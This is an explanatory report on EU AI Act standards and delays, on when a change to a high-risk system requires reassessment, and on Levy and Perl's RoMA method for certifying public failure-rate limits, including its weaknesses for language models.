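| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable since October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness | Still in development in September 2026 |

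CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards in July, and the standard became applicable in October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Estonian standards body EVS says it mainly helps companies comply with Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. A company could follow the standard and still have no official guidance on how many errors its hiring software may make.

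iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that receive a positive response during consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on such drafts will be addressed only in the next version. An expert who objected to a weak testing rule might therefore see it take effect anyway.

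Who writes the standards matters because any number in them would amount to a public decision about acceptable risk. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the 2026 regulation postponed them, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. No provider has therefore had to meet the consistency and threshold requirements yet.

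### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must reassess a system after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

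This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that the FDA approves the plan, whereas the hiring company would approve its own. Suppose its plan permits any new model that makes at most 10 errors on 500 test applications (2%). A model with a true error rate of 3% would pass about one time in nine, and the company could keep trying new models until one passed.

A change by the supplier of a foundation model is harder to classify, because the provider may not have planned it or known about it. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty doesn't expressly require notice of every update.

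Even an accurate model name may not identify what the provider assessed. In Suzuki's tests on medical-device documents, one Claude model changed its verdict on 4 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service but on none through Amazon's. A Gemini model gave the same verdict on each request in all five runs within a day, but its verdict on one or two requests changed between the first day and the second, so tests on a single day would have made it look stable. An assessment should therefore record the hosting service as well as the model, and include tests on several days.

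Systems already in use when the new rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same "type and model" if one unit was lawfully on the market in time. This is easy to apply to a machine with a model number, but for hiring software on a company's servers, authorities will have to decide whether a new foundation model, system prompt or temperature setting counts as a significant design change. If such changes don't count, a company could release a system in November 2027 and keep improving it for years without an assessment.

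### A public limit on the failure rate

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability for an AI system and define the conditions in which the system must work. The developer would then use a statistical procedure, RoMA, to show that the system stays within that limit. They compare choosing the failure limit to setting a speed limit, which reflects a decision to accept some accidents in return for mobility.

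RoMA starts with an input the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the system gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and if they don't, it tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a set limit.

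Suppose the wrong answers' scores average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is 0.50. The limit is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even if the tester made only 1,000 copies. This estimate is reliable only if the scores follow the curve that far from the average. If one alteration in a million triggers an unusual weakness, 1,000 copies will almost certainly miss it, and the calculated probability will be a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA could certify an unsafe system in this way.

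To cover more than one photograph, an extension called gRoMA averages the results for a random set of inputs. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no bell curve. For n inputs and 99% confidence, the margin is

√(ln 100 / 2n)

A margin of 1% requires about 23,000 inputs. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion, compared with 4.6 billion failure-free tests under the ordinary zero-failure calculation. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative", and at aviation's failure rates it requires too many tests for anyone to obtain the certificate.

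Levy and Perl's demonstration sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours for an automatic braking system whose camera must recognise pedestrians. The authority would divide this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often cars encounter it. Levy and Perl describe how a regulator could organise the test, but they report no measured failure rate and leave a trial on a real system to future work, so they do not show that any braking system could pass.

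gRoMA also tests alterations only to photographs that the system already classifies correctly, so a system that missed 2% of pedestrians in unaltered photographs could still get a perfect score.

### Whether the method works for text

RoMA needs a fixed list of possible answers, a score for each, and a way to tell which is right. The hiring software could meet these conditions if it chose only between "interview" and "reject" and experts had agreed on the right answers. A chatbot writing a paragraph of medical advice could not, because countless versions of the paragraph would be acceptable.

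RoMA can also underestimate the chance of failure when a system uses randomness to choose its answers. It counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the answer's score reaches the limit, which makes sense if the system always gives its highest-scoring answer. But at temperature 1, a wrong answer with a score of 0.20, as in the example above, would appear about one time in five, although RoMA's estimated chance of failure was one in a billion.

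The bell-curve assumption is also unreliable for text. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, in which case RoMA's formal guarantee did not apply. In one comparison, RoMA still estimated 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. An error of that size is small enough for checking a limit of one failure in ten, but too large for a limit of one in 10,000.

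Levy and Perl suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning, because the scores then usually fit the curve. But users will still make typing errors, so a regulator shouldn't accept this test just for that reason.

A regulator could keep the public limit but replace RoMA with ordinary repeated testing. Repeated testing does not assume a bell curve and includes the effects of sampling, but it needs many more tests for rare failures. The Commission might set such limits for one use at a time, through harmonised standards or its own specifications.

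### The case that language models cannot comply

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that language models cannot satisfy EU cybersecurity law, including Article 15 of the AI Act, because their answers are irregular and nobody fully understands how they work. He considers even 99% accuracy too low for security systems that handle thousands of queries a second. At 5,000 queries a second, that would mean 50 errors every second.

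He prefers symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and so behaves predictably. He thinks good security practice requires engineers to understand every component, partly so that investigators can find out what went wrong after a failure. A certificate like the one Levy and Perl propose would not help with that, because it limits how often a system fails but doesn't explain any particular failure.

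Ludvigsen's practical warning is more convincing than his legal conclusion. He identifies no error limit in the laws he discusses, and he notes that Article 15 requires only "appropriate" cybersecurity, a weaker standard than the state of the art. He also ran no tests, and the studies he cites on AI-written code date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Ludvigsen's argument concerns security infrastructure, where an attacker needs to find only one error and can keep trying. It doesn't carry over directly to hiring software, because a provider might be able to show that the software's error rate is low and steady. Ludvigsen also accepts that placing other systems around a language model can reduce the risk, much like the fixed limits and monitors proposed for medical and vehicle software.
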